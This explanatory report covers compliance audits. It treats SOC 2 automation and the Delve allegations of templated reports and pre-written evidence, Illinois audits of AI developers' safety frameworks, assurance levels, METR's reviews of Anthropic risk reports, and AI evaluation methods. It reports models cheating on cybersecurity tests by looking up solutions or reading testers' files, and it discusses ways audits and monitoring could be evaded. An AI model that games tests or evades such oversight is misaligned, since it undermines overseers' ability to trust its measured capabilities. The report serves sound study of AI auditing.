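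A firm that introduces a new tool in stages could measure its effect by choosing at random which audits get it first. It could then compare audits with and without the tool on errors found, hours spent on false alarms and problems found in later reviews. The firm would need many audits because serious errors are rare, but this would give better evidence than comparing company-wide figures from before and after a billion-dollar programme.

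## SOC 2 automation and the Delve case

An audit firm usually chooses the software it uses to test a client's transactions, but in a SOC 2 examination the company being examined often buys the software that gathers the evidence. The vendor may also introduce the company to an accountant. Dozens of vendors sell such tools, and some promise a result in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused one vendor, the start-up Delve, of supplying false evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them, which Delve denies.

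### From connected systems to an opinion

A SOC 2 tool connects to the company's systems, such as its cloud provider and staff directory. It copies settings and account lists into a dashboard, so the company doesn't have to send its accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. It then tests the data against fixed rules. Suppose the company's policy is to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. The tool compares the list of people who have left with the list of open accounts. If an engineer left on March 3 and her account stayed open until March 10, the tool flags it as six days late.

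Many controls produce no record in a connected system. For these, staff upload evidence such as security policies, training records, screenshots of laptop settings and meeting minutes. The tool links each item to the SOC 2 criteria it supports, using a list the vendor drew up. The accountant then reviews the evidence, performs tests and writes an opinion.

| Step | Who or what does it | Is it deterministic? |
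|---|---|---|
| Read settings and account lists | Software | Yes, for the same data |
| Compare them with rules | Software | Yes, once someone has set the rules |
| Supply policies, screenshots and minutes | The company's staff | No, though software can check that a file exists |
| Link evidence to criteria | Software, using the vendor's list | Yes, but drawing up the list took judgment |
| Describe the system and its controls | The company's management | No |
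| Choose tests and weigh exceptions | The accountant | No, though some of the tests are |
| Give the opinion | The accountant | No |

In the example, the rule shows that the account closed late. The accountant still has to find out whether anyone used it in those six days and whether other accounts stayed open too, then decide whether the control worked well enough over the period. Most of the new vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't give that opinion. A dashboard that shows "100% compliant" means only that the company has finished the vendor's list of tasks. The Journal of Accountancy points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

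### The allegations

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and took it through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Delve advertised AI agents that would make companies compliant in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts its value at $300 million. In late December, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of customers to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to their draft audit reports open to the public. People who describe themselves as Delve customers analysed the files and published their findings in *Delve* (2026), under the name DeepDelver.

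The leak included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and one sentence about security software appears in 493 of them. Some later accounts, such as WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, restated this as 493 nearly identical reports. DeepDelver argues that the reports differed in little more than the company's name, description, diagrams and signature, but one shared sentence isn't enough to show that.

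Shared results in the auditor's part of a report are harder to explain than shared text in management's part. Management describes the system and its controls, and an honest company might adapt a template to do so. The auditor writes the opinion, the tests and their results. The sentence in the 493 drafts is in management's part.

All 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not fully test the same four controls because no relevant events had occurred. According to the drafts, no company had a security incident, made a significant change to a key person's role or lost a customer during the period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. Some of the leaked files were trial runs or duplicates. If only 200 belonged to different companies, and each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 200 did so would be less than 1 in 28,000. The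 fourth control was cyberattack insurance. The drafts described it as untestable because no attack had occurred, but an auditor can test it by asking to see the policy.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion, although the customer had not yet described its system. Where someone had typed nonsense such as "sdf" into the spreadsheet, the same nonsense appeared in the matching draft, which suggests that a script generated the draft.

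The other main allegation is that Delve supplied evidence of events that never took place. One form had fields for the date, attendees, minutes and approver of a board meeting, and Delve had already filled in the minutes. DeepDelver's company accepted them for a meeting that never happened, along with a standard set of ten risks and pre-written responses to three imaginary security incidents. Delve also allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had missed the deadline. Much of this allegation depends on a customer who admits to submitting false evidence and so has a reason to blame the vendor.

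### Delve's reply

According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report. The company argues that overlapping text is normal because customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on published standards and Delve uses templates that auditors provide. It describes its pre-written policies and minutes as starting points that customers must review and change.

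The template explanation is convincing for the list of controls and much of the standard wording, but it does not explain why 259 drafts stated the same facts about different companies. Delve says customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That order would be harmless if the draft left the test results blank, or if the auditors replaced any results in it with their own.

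DeepDelver compared one company's draft report with the final version, found that the auditor had added only a digital signature, and says the same is true of the other companies. An auditor could still have tested the controls and left the text unchanged because every control passed. The auditors' working papers could show whether this happened, because they should record which items the auditor tested, when, and with what result.

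The dispute over the minutes depends on how customers used the templates. A template is useful when completed after a real meeting, but it becomes false evidence if someone submits it with an invented date. Delve makes customers responsible for how they use them. But Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* lists among the company's improvements making it "unambiguously clear" that templates are only starting points, which suggests that the platform had not been clear enough before.

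In the same statement, Kaushik apologised for falling short of Delve's own standard. The company removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and halted any automation that interacts with auditors' work. A company might take these steps to win back customers, so they don't amount to an admission of fraud.

Kaushik blamed the leak on a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences. In December he had told customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both explanations could be true if someone copied a file that Delve had left open, but how the files got out has little bearing on whether the reports were honest.

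### Events since March 2026

Delve and Y Combinator split in early April. Kocalar described this as just "parting ways", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a reportedly leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The audit reports may not have been the only reason. Delve was also accused of passing off another Y Combinator company's software as its own. Kaushik replies that the software was open source, with a licence that allows commercial use.

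The litigation is indirectly connected to the allegations. After a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, Lisa Gill filed a class action against the company in California federal court on April 1. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links the breach to Mercor's reliance on Delve, but the claims it describes concern Mercor's security. A court could decide them without ruling on whether Delve's reports were false. WeMoral also mentions a class action but doesn't name the court, so it may be referring to the same case.

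On May 12, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the case as allegations. The press coverage adds little evidence, because much of it retells DeepDelver's post. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, for example, Oliver finds the allegations specific enough to take seriously but says he has not verified them.

The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (April 2026) warns accountants that business arrangements with SOC 2 tool vendors can seriously threaten their compliance with the AICPA code of conduct. In May, the AICPA issued an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains the alert without naming Delve.

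Reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the risk appears high, they may compare several examinations, often about five. Examinations with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are "nonconforming", which means they fall short of professional standards in at least one material respect. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay for an outside review of completed work.

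### False evidence

Delve's software marked the board meeting task as complete once every field in the form had an entry, even if the date was invented and the minutes were pre-written. A stricter rule could reject minutes that match the default text, but a customer could get around it by changing a few words or asking a language model to write new minutes.

AI can then repeat the false evidence to other companies. Delve's AI questionnaire tool answered about 70% of the security questions that DeepDelver's company received from a potential client. It drew on the company's policies, which described central management of all laptops and regular tests of restoring backups, although the company did neither. A more accurate model would have repeated the same false statements.

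An independent auditor can also receive false evidence. DeepDelver describes a report that an established audit firm wrote for Lovable, a software company that used Delve. The auditor's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, but management's description contained Delve's standard text, and the evidence allegedly included the same board minutes that other Delve customers had. According to AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), this problem arises whenever people treat policies or dashboards as proxies for how a company operates.

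### Auditors who depend on the vendor

Companies normally pay for their own audits, including financial audits, so auditors have a reason to keep clients happy. Referrals from a vendor can make this pressure much stronger. Suppose an accounting firm examines 200 of one vendor's customers a year at $2,000 each. If the firm refuses one of them a clean opinion, it might lose $2,000 a year from that customer, or $400,000 a year if the vendor then sends all its customers elsewhere.

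Actual fees may be lower. DeepDelver says an intermediary offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits together for less than $2,000, but has not published the messages. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would pay for a total of 20 hours of work across both audits.

The Journal of Accountancy warns that an accountant's independence is in question if the accountant accepts unrealistic deadlines or the vendor promises favourable results. According to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), the AICPA advises that professional standards must determine the scope, timing, evidence and conclusions of an examination, whatever the commercial relationship.

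Better rules in the software wouldn't restore an auditor's independence. The tool could correctly flag the engineer's late account, but an auditor who wanted to please the vendor could still leave it out of the report. If customers choose and pay the auditor themselves, the vendor has less influence over the auditor, but the customers still have some. Delve says its customers are free to choose any auditor, but that freedom is a weak safeguard if most of them accept the auditor Delve suggests.

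### Buyers who do not read the report

Many business customers ask for a SOC 2 report because their own purchasing rules require one. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies never opened the report. Others asked for the risk assessment and the results of a penetration test, which is a simulated attack on a company's systems. DeepDelver's company had run only an automated scan, so it had no such results. It lost several deals while those security reviews dragged on.

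A careful reader could have found some problems in the reports themselves. One leaked report listed security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy in its scope, but DeepDelver found controls and tests only for security. A reader could spot this gap by comparing the opening pages with the list of tests, and could spot the odd result for the insurance control just as easily.

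Buyers can also look into the accounting firm. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies that commission a SOC 2 report to check the firm's size, capacity and peer review results, and the same facts would help a buyer judge a finished report. A firm with three examiners that signs 1,000 reports a year has less than one working day of examiner time per report. A buyer can work this out in a few minutes, but one who only confirms that a report exists won't do so, and won't benefit from an accurate list of exceptions either.

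Liability for a flawed certification may rest with the companies that relied on it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Buyers may therefore bear the consequences of not reading the report.

### Checks that would help

An auditor who reads settings directly from the cloud provider doesn't have to trust a screenshot. Ideally the auditor has her own read-only access, because data could change as it passes through the compliance vendor's tool. Direct access misses any system the company hasn't connected, and it can't confirm that a board meeting took place. For such events, the auditor can look for records outside the compliance tool, such as calendar entries or a penetration tester's invoice. Several employees could still work together to fake these records, but that takes far more effort than accepting a default form.

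Comparing reports can expose copied results, as it did in the Delve leak. The comparison should focus on results, sample sizes and risk assessments, since honest firms also share standard wording. A reviewer who reads only one report can't detect copying, and even five may be too few. If a firm copies its results in 60% of its reports, five reports chosen at random would include at least two copied ones about 91% of the time. If it copies only 20%, the figure falls to 26%.

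Language models make comparing the wording of reports a weaker check, because they can reword the same invented results so that no two reports share a sentence. The reports would still look suspicious if their facts were too similar, for example if no company ever lost a customer, but a model could vary the facts too.

Re-performing the auditor's tests is more direct. A peer reviewer could pick 25 employees who left during the period and check when the company closed their accounts. If the company closed 10% of accounts late, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them, but if it closed 2% late, the chance would be only 40%. The reviewer could then see whether the original auditor had reported the problem. Re-performance needs records that still exist, so it may fail if the company kept no log of past settings. It also costs too much for every buyer to repeat,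 so buyers need an auditor they can trust.

### The case for honest automation

DeepDelver complains that Delve automated too little. By its count, only 14 of Delve's integrations connected to another system, while more than 100 just collected forms and screenshots. Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations and related services, and Kaushik refers to more than 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, much of the false evidence came from pre-written forms, and real automated checks would have been an improvement.

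Automated checks can give better evidence than the manual methods they replace. If a company switches off multi-factor authentication for 10 days in a 90-day period, a screenshot taken on a random day has an 11% chance of showing the problem, while a daily check of the right setting would catch it. Repeating the check takes almost no effort, so the accountant can spend more time on the exceptions. Vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible, which could matter to a small company that can't spare hundreds of hours for paperwork. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that the tools show how examiners could use modern technology, provided they maintain quality.

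The Delve case can't show how often automated SOC 2 examinations go wrong. The leaked drafts came from one vendor, mostly involved one audit firm and became public only because someone copied them. There are some signs of a wider problem. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from certain high-volume providers are "exactly the same" apart from the client's logo. He said this before DeepDelver's post appeared, but his firm competes with cheaper examiners.

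The AICPA could provide better numbers by publishing how many SOC 2 examinations its peer reviews checked and how many of those were nonconforming. Reviewers who concentrate on the riskiest firms would find a higher rate of nonconformity than is typical, so an industry-wide estimate would also need a random sample of firms.

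## Auditing AI developers against their safety frameworks

An audit of an AI developer starts much like a SOC 2 audit, in which the auditor tests a company against controls it chose itself. Many companies that build the most capable models have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules for assessing and managing severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. From 2028, an Illinois law will require outside auditors to check whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. No developer has yet had to undergo such an audit, so most expectations about these audits rest on the text of the law, proposals and experience in other fields, though a few voluntary reviews give more direct evidence.

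### What a framework commits a developer to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs four dangerous capabilities with safeguards. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that can do this, Anthropic plans to keep screening requests and answers for dangerous content, using programs called *classifiers* that are at least as robust as its original ones. It must also publish Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models.

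Other parts of the policy are less binding. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, although it expects to meet some of them. An auditor has to separate these statements from binding commitments before testing anything, because a missing Risk Report is a breach but a missed roadmap goal is not. The auditor also has to apply the version of the policy in force at the time, because Anthropic issued five between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

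Even a numerical threshold can require judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. The multiplication is exact, but someone has to measure progress and decide whether AI plausibly caused the increase.

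### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit duty applies to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

From January 1, 2028, these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of its models. They must also hire an auditor every year, starting on the same day or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 may therefore have only a few weeks of legally required compliance to test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*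 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before then.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may forbid notes and copies. Those limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers, the records that a later reviewer of the audit would need most.

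The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

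The Act limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, public reports and misleading statements. The audit therefore doesn't cover incident deadlines or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general.

The Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A developer can incur a penalty by skipping the audit or violating its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

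Neither California's nor New York's law requires an audit. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while New York's is 100.

### Which duties a rule can settle

The table sorts the main questions under the Act by the kind of answer they allow.

| Question | Fixed rule or judgment? | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
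|---|---|---|---|
| Did training use more than 10²⁶ operations? | Rule, once someone defines what counts | Records of chips, hours and workloads for every stage of training | The developer and any cloud provider |
| Was revenue above $500 million? | Rule | Accounts of the company and its affiliates | The developer and its financial auditor |
| Did the company publish a changed framework within 30 days? | Rule for the date, judgment for whether the change was material | Dated versions and internal approvals | The public has the web page, the developer has the rest |
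| Did the state receive summaries of risks from internal use on schedule? | Rule | Filing receipts | The developer and the state |
| Did the company report an incident within 72 hours? | Rule for the interval, judgment for when it began | Incident logs, staff messages and the report | The state has the report, the developer has the rest |
| Was a deviation from the framework material? | Judgment | Decision records and an estimate of the added risk | The developer |
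| Are internal controls adequate? | Judgment | Records of the controls in use, interviews and repeated tests | The developer and its staff |
| Is a risk assessment sound? | Judgment | Test results, the reasoning behind them and access to the model | Mostly the developer, partly outside evaluators |

Two competent people could program different counts of training compute, even though it looks like the simplest item. The Act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but it doesn't mention the computing power a company spends on generating training data with another model. This matters mainly for companies close to the limit. Suppose 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run for 60 days. At 40% of capacity, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the limit, but at 38% they perform about 0.98 × 10²⁶, which is below it.

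The 72-hour deadline has a similar weak point. The period begins when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer notices strange activity at 9 a.m. on Monday, the security team confirms the cause at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and the company reports the incident at 9 a.m. on Friday. The report is on time if the period began on Wednesday (48 hours) and late if it began on Monday (96 hours). Software can calculate the elapsed time, but a person has to decide whether the engineer knew enough on Monday to start the period. The required audit does not cover this deadline, but the auditor must still check that the developer follows its own framework for handling incidents.

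The last column of the table shows that outsiders can check publication dates themselves, but for almost everything else they depend on records that the developer holds.

### Following a framework and having a good one

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *compliance* reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from *adequacy* reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to mitigate the risks. The distinction matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

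Anthropic's account of its first year under its policy contains examples of both concerns. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one set of model tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Anyone with the dates can detect the delay, which probably made little difference to safety. The weak tests take expertise to spot and could matter more, because they might make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

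Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. That may have been sensible, but a compliance review can't show whether it was, because a company that loosens a rule can become compliant without changing what it does.

The Illinois Act is mostly about compliance. A framework must describe the developer's approach to each of the ten topics, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk. The Act addresses adequacy mainly by requiring the auditor to assess internal controls and by forbidding, in Section 10, materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called a risk "very low" on poor evidence might break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. To decide, the auditor would have to judge the evidence behind the claim.

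### Who could do the work, and with what information

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of reviewer on five criteria, and none scores high on all five. The Big Four accounting firms rate high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Firms that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. Consulting, law, security audit and AI audit firms have other gaps. The researchers therefore favour pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm or other specialists. The ratings are their own judgments, and one of the researchers works for METR.

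The paper sorts evidence into four tiers, which an auditor could apply to Anthropic's promise to maintain classifiers:

- *Structural* evidence, such as an organisation chart, would show who is responsible for them.
- *Procedural* evidence, such as an approval email, would show that someone signed off on their installation.
- *Operational* evidence, such as an interview or a demonstration, would show how staff use them.
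- *Technical* evidence, such as system logs, would show whether they screened the requests they should have.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who read only policies and organisation charts would probably have missed it too. If the gap was visible in settings or logs, a daily automatic comparison with the policy could have caught it within a day, just as the script described earlier finds administrator accounts without multi-factor authentication.

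A reviewer also has to decide how to make the framework testable. Grading each commitment as written takes the least work, but a vague commitment then gets a vague grade. Another option is to translate commitments into controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. Their five yes-or-no controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing threats every quarter. A company could pass all five while the safety case was out of date. A third method grades the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, but it takes more work to set up.

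In the paper's "minimalist" version, a Big Four firm examines structural evidence and the company announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, the firm and specialists use all four tiers, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The Illinois Act requires far more access and disclosure than the minimalist version, but it does not require a developer to delay a release after a bad audit.

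### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how confident they can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without safety filters, and some internal information | Practices that differ from the documents, and undisclosed systems |
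| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some internal details of key systems, samples of training logs, computing records, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
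| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

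Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit could therefore cost as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation. Publicity and the larger penalties for later violations may give developers a stronger reason to comply than the first fine.

The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. Its provisions for access to unredacted documents and a detailed assessment of controls resemble parts of AAL-2, but it doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test a model or repeat the developer's tests, so two auditors could both comply with the Act while providing very different degrees of assurance.

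Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the main public model, while a riskier version runs inside the company or for one customer.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the system people use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
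- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not, for example when a model gains tools and carries out a long series of actions.
- The public product is secure, but the stored model is not, so a thief could run it without any of the safeguards.

The classifier gap supports this argument, since testing a model alone can't show whether its filters are running. But an audit of the whole company costs more and exposes more secrets. It also can't examine everything in equal depth, so its conclusion depends on which systems the auditor samples. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could earn money from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

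### The reviews published so far

METR has reviewed at least three of Anthropic's risk assessments. It judged Anthropic's arguments about particular risks, not whether the company follows its whole framework, so these reviews are closer to assessments of adequacy than of compliance.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR again saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

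The most detailed findings are in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

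The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether every employee thought the chance was 45% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that employees can estimate such things accurately, and noted that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers.

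Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct summary was that 15 participants answered below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR (2026) called this error a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

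A simple count would have revealed the mistake, but only to someone who knew each person's answer, which METR learned from Anthropic. Recognizing the weakness of a 50% cut-off requires judgment, and a recount would not reveal it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, during months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" would not have shown that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. An Illinois auditor who wrote only that a developer had "substantially complied" could leave out the same kind of information.

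The review was also limited as an independent check because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Illinois will require the developer to publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions, which removes the veto.

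The work took more than seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27, and the findings do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Annual auditing has the same problem on a larger scale, since a company may release several models between audits.

### Objections to outside audits

Few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Illinois lets an audit firm hire outside experts, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to increase the supply. But the experts who are best qualified often already test models for the developers. An evaluation firm that helped audit a risk assessment based on its own tests would be checking its own work. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, which protects independence but leaves fewer experts to choose from.

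Developers also worry that auditors could leak secrets or give attackers another way in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Readers can't estimate the risk of a single audit from that figure without knowing how many companies and suppliers were involved. The proposed safeguards include supervised reading rooms, logs of every file an auditor opens and limits on what each team member can see.

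Another proposal is to have AI summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need to know what the AI leaves out. Summaries of board minutes raise the same problem, but it is harder to solve when the auditor is not allowed to read the original.

Audits could also turn into box-ticking, especially if the commitments are vague. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with conditions. For example, a company that "may" consult outside experts could specify which test result would require it to do so. The Illinois penalties discourage this, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and a precise promise is easier to break. The auditor could counter this by listing every commitment too vague to test, as Homewood and colleagues also suggest. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

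The hardest problem may be that the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. It would face pressure similar to that on accountants who depend on referrals from a SOC 2 vendor, as in the Delve case. Concern for its reputation gives an auditor a reason to be rigorous, but only if outsiders can recognise a poor audit, and they will see only a redacted report.

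Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment of the auditor by someone other than the audited company. The Illinois Act already charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs, so legislators could implement the last recommendation by adding audit fees to that charge and letting the state choose the auditor.

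## Evaluating AI models as audit evidence

Much of the evidence in an AI developer's risk assessment comes from *model evaluations*, in which people give a model a set of tasks and measure what it does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. The claim is only as sound as those tests, so an auditor has to know how the developer produced the score and what conclusions it can support.

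### From a test run to a claim about safety

An evaluation has four steps: running the test, grading the output, comparing the score with a threshold, and inferring how the model will behave in real use.

| Step | What anyone can repeat exactly | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | The tasks and settings, though the model's answers may differ | Which tasks and tools to give the model, and how many attempts |
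| Grade the output | A comparison with a stored answer | Whether an open-ended action was harmful or broke a rule |
| Compare with a threshold | The arithmetic | Where to set the threshold, and what to do if the margin of error includes it |
| Infer behaviour in real use | Nothing | Whether the test resembles real use closely enough |

An auditor who reruns a test may get different answers, but anyone can regrade the saved record of the original run, which makes it valuable evidence. As in the tests on company filings, the result also depends on the software around the model, called the *harness*. OpenAI points out that a model may finish a task in a harness that retries failed actions but never complete it in a simpler harness. A developer who claims that a model can't carry out an attack should therefore test it in a strong harness, since an attacker could build one too.

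Exact grading can still give a misleading score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of text. A program can grade such a task by comparing two strings. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Without those passes, the average was 26.1%.

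Suppose a developer's safety framework required extra safeguards above 30%. The average would be above the limit using one count and below it using the other, and both calculations are exact. Someone would have to decide which count to use. The lower figure is better evidence of skill at the intended tasks, but some models found the answer by reading files in the testers' own systems, and a security auditor might also worry about that skill.

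Cheating rates can have different denominators. Kouremetis cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. If one run in ten succeeds, a rate of 3% among successful runs is the same as 0.3% of all runs. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of cheating it reported, but warns that its figures include only the cases its tool detected.

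### Checking an agent's record against its instructions

An auditor often has to test whether staff followed a procedure as well as whether the result was right. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions. The model then compares the record of the agent's actions with those rules and scores several aspects of the agent's conduct from 0 to 100.

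In one example, an airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent cancelled the right ones, so it got full marks from the benchmark's own scorer, which looks at the final database and what the agent told the customer. AgentPex gave it 85 because the agent had combined text to the customer and a booking-system command in one message, offered an opinion on the new itinerary and failed to check that the cancellations had gone through.

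AgentPex uses a model for nearly all its grading, although a short program could check several of the rules.

| Instruction to the agent | Could a fixed rule check it? |
|---|---|
| Don't write to the customer and issue a command in the same message | Yes |
| Give each command the right type of data | Yes |
| Verify the customer's identity before changing an account | Yes, if verification leaves its own entry in the record |
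| Use the calculator for sums | Partly, because the program must also recognise a sum in ordinary text |
| Don't make subjective comments | No |

Sharma and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of rule in future tools, which would give an auditor exact counts for part of the work. For example, AgentPex counted 449 cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined text with a command, 29 for GPT-4.1 and none for o4-mini, and anyone could confirm those numbers without using a model.

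The only fixed part of the grading is the formula for the overall score:

overall score = the lower of (the lowest score on a critical aspect) and (the weighted average of all scores).

An agent that scores 40 on a critical aspect can't score above 40 overall. But one mistake may lower several scores if the model has extracted the same rule under two headings.

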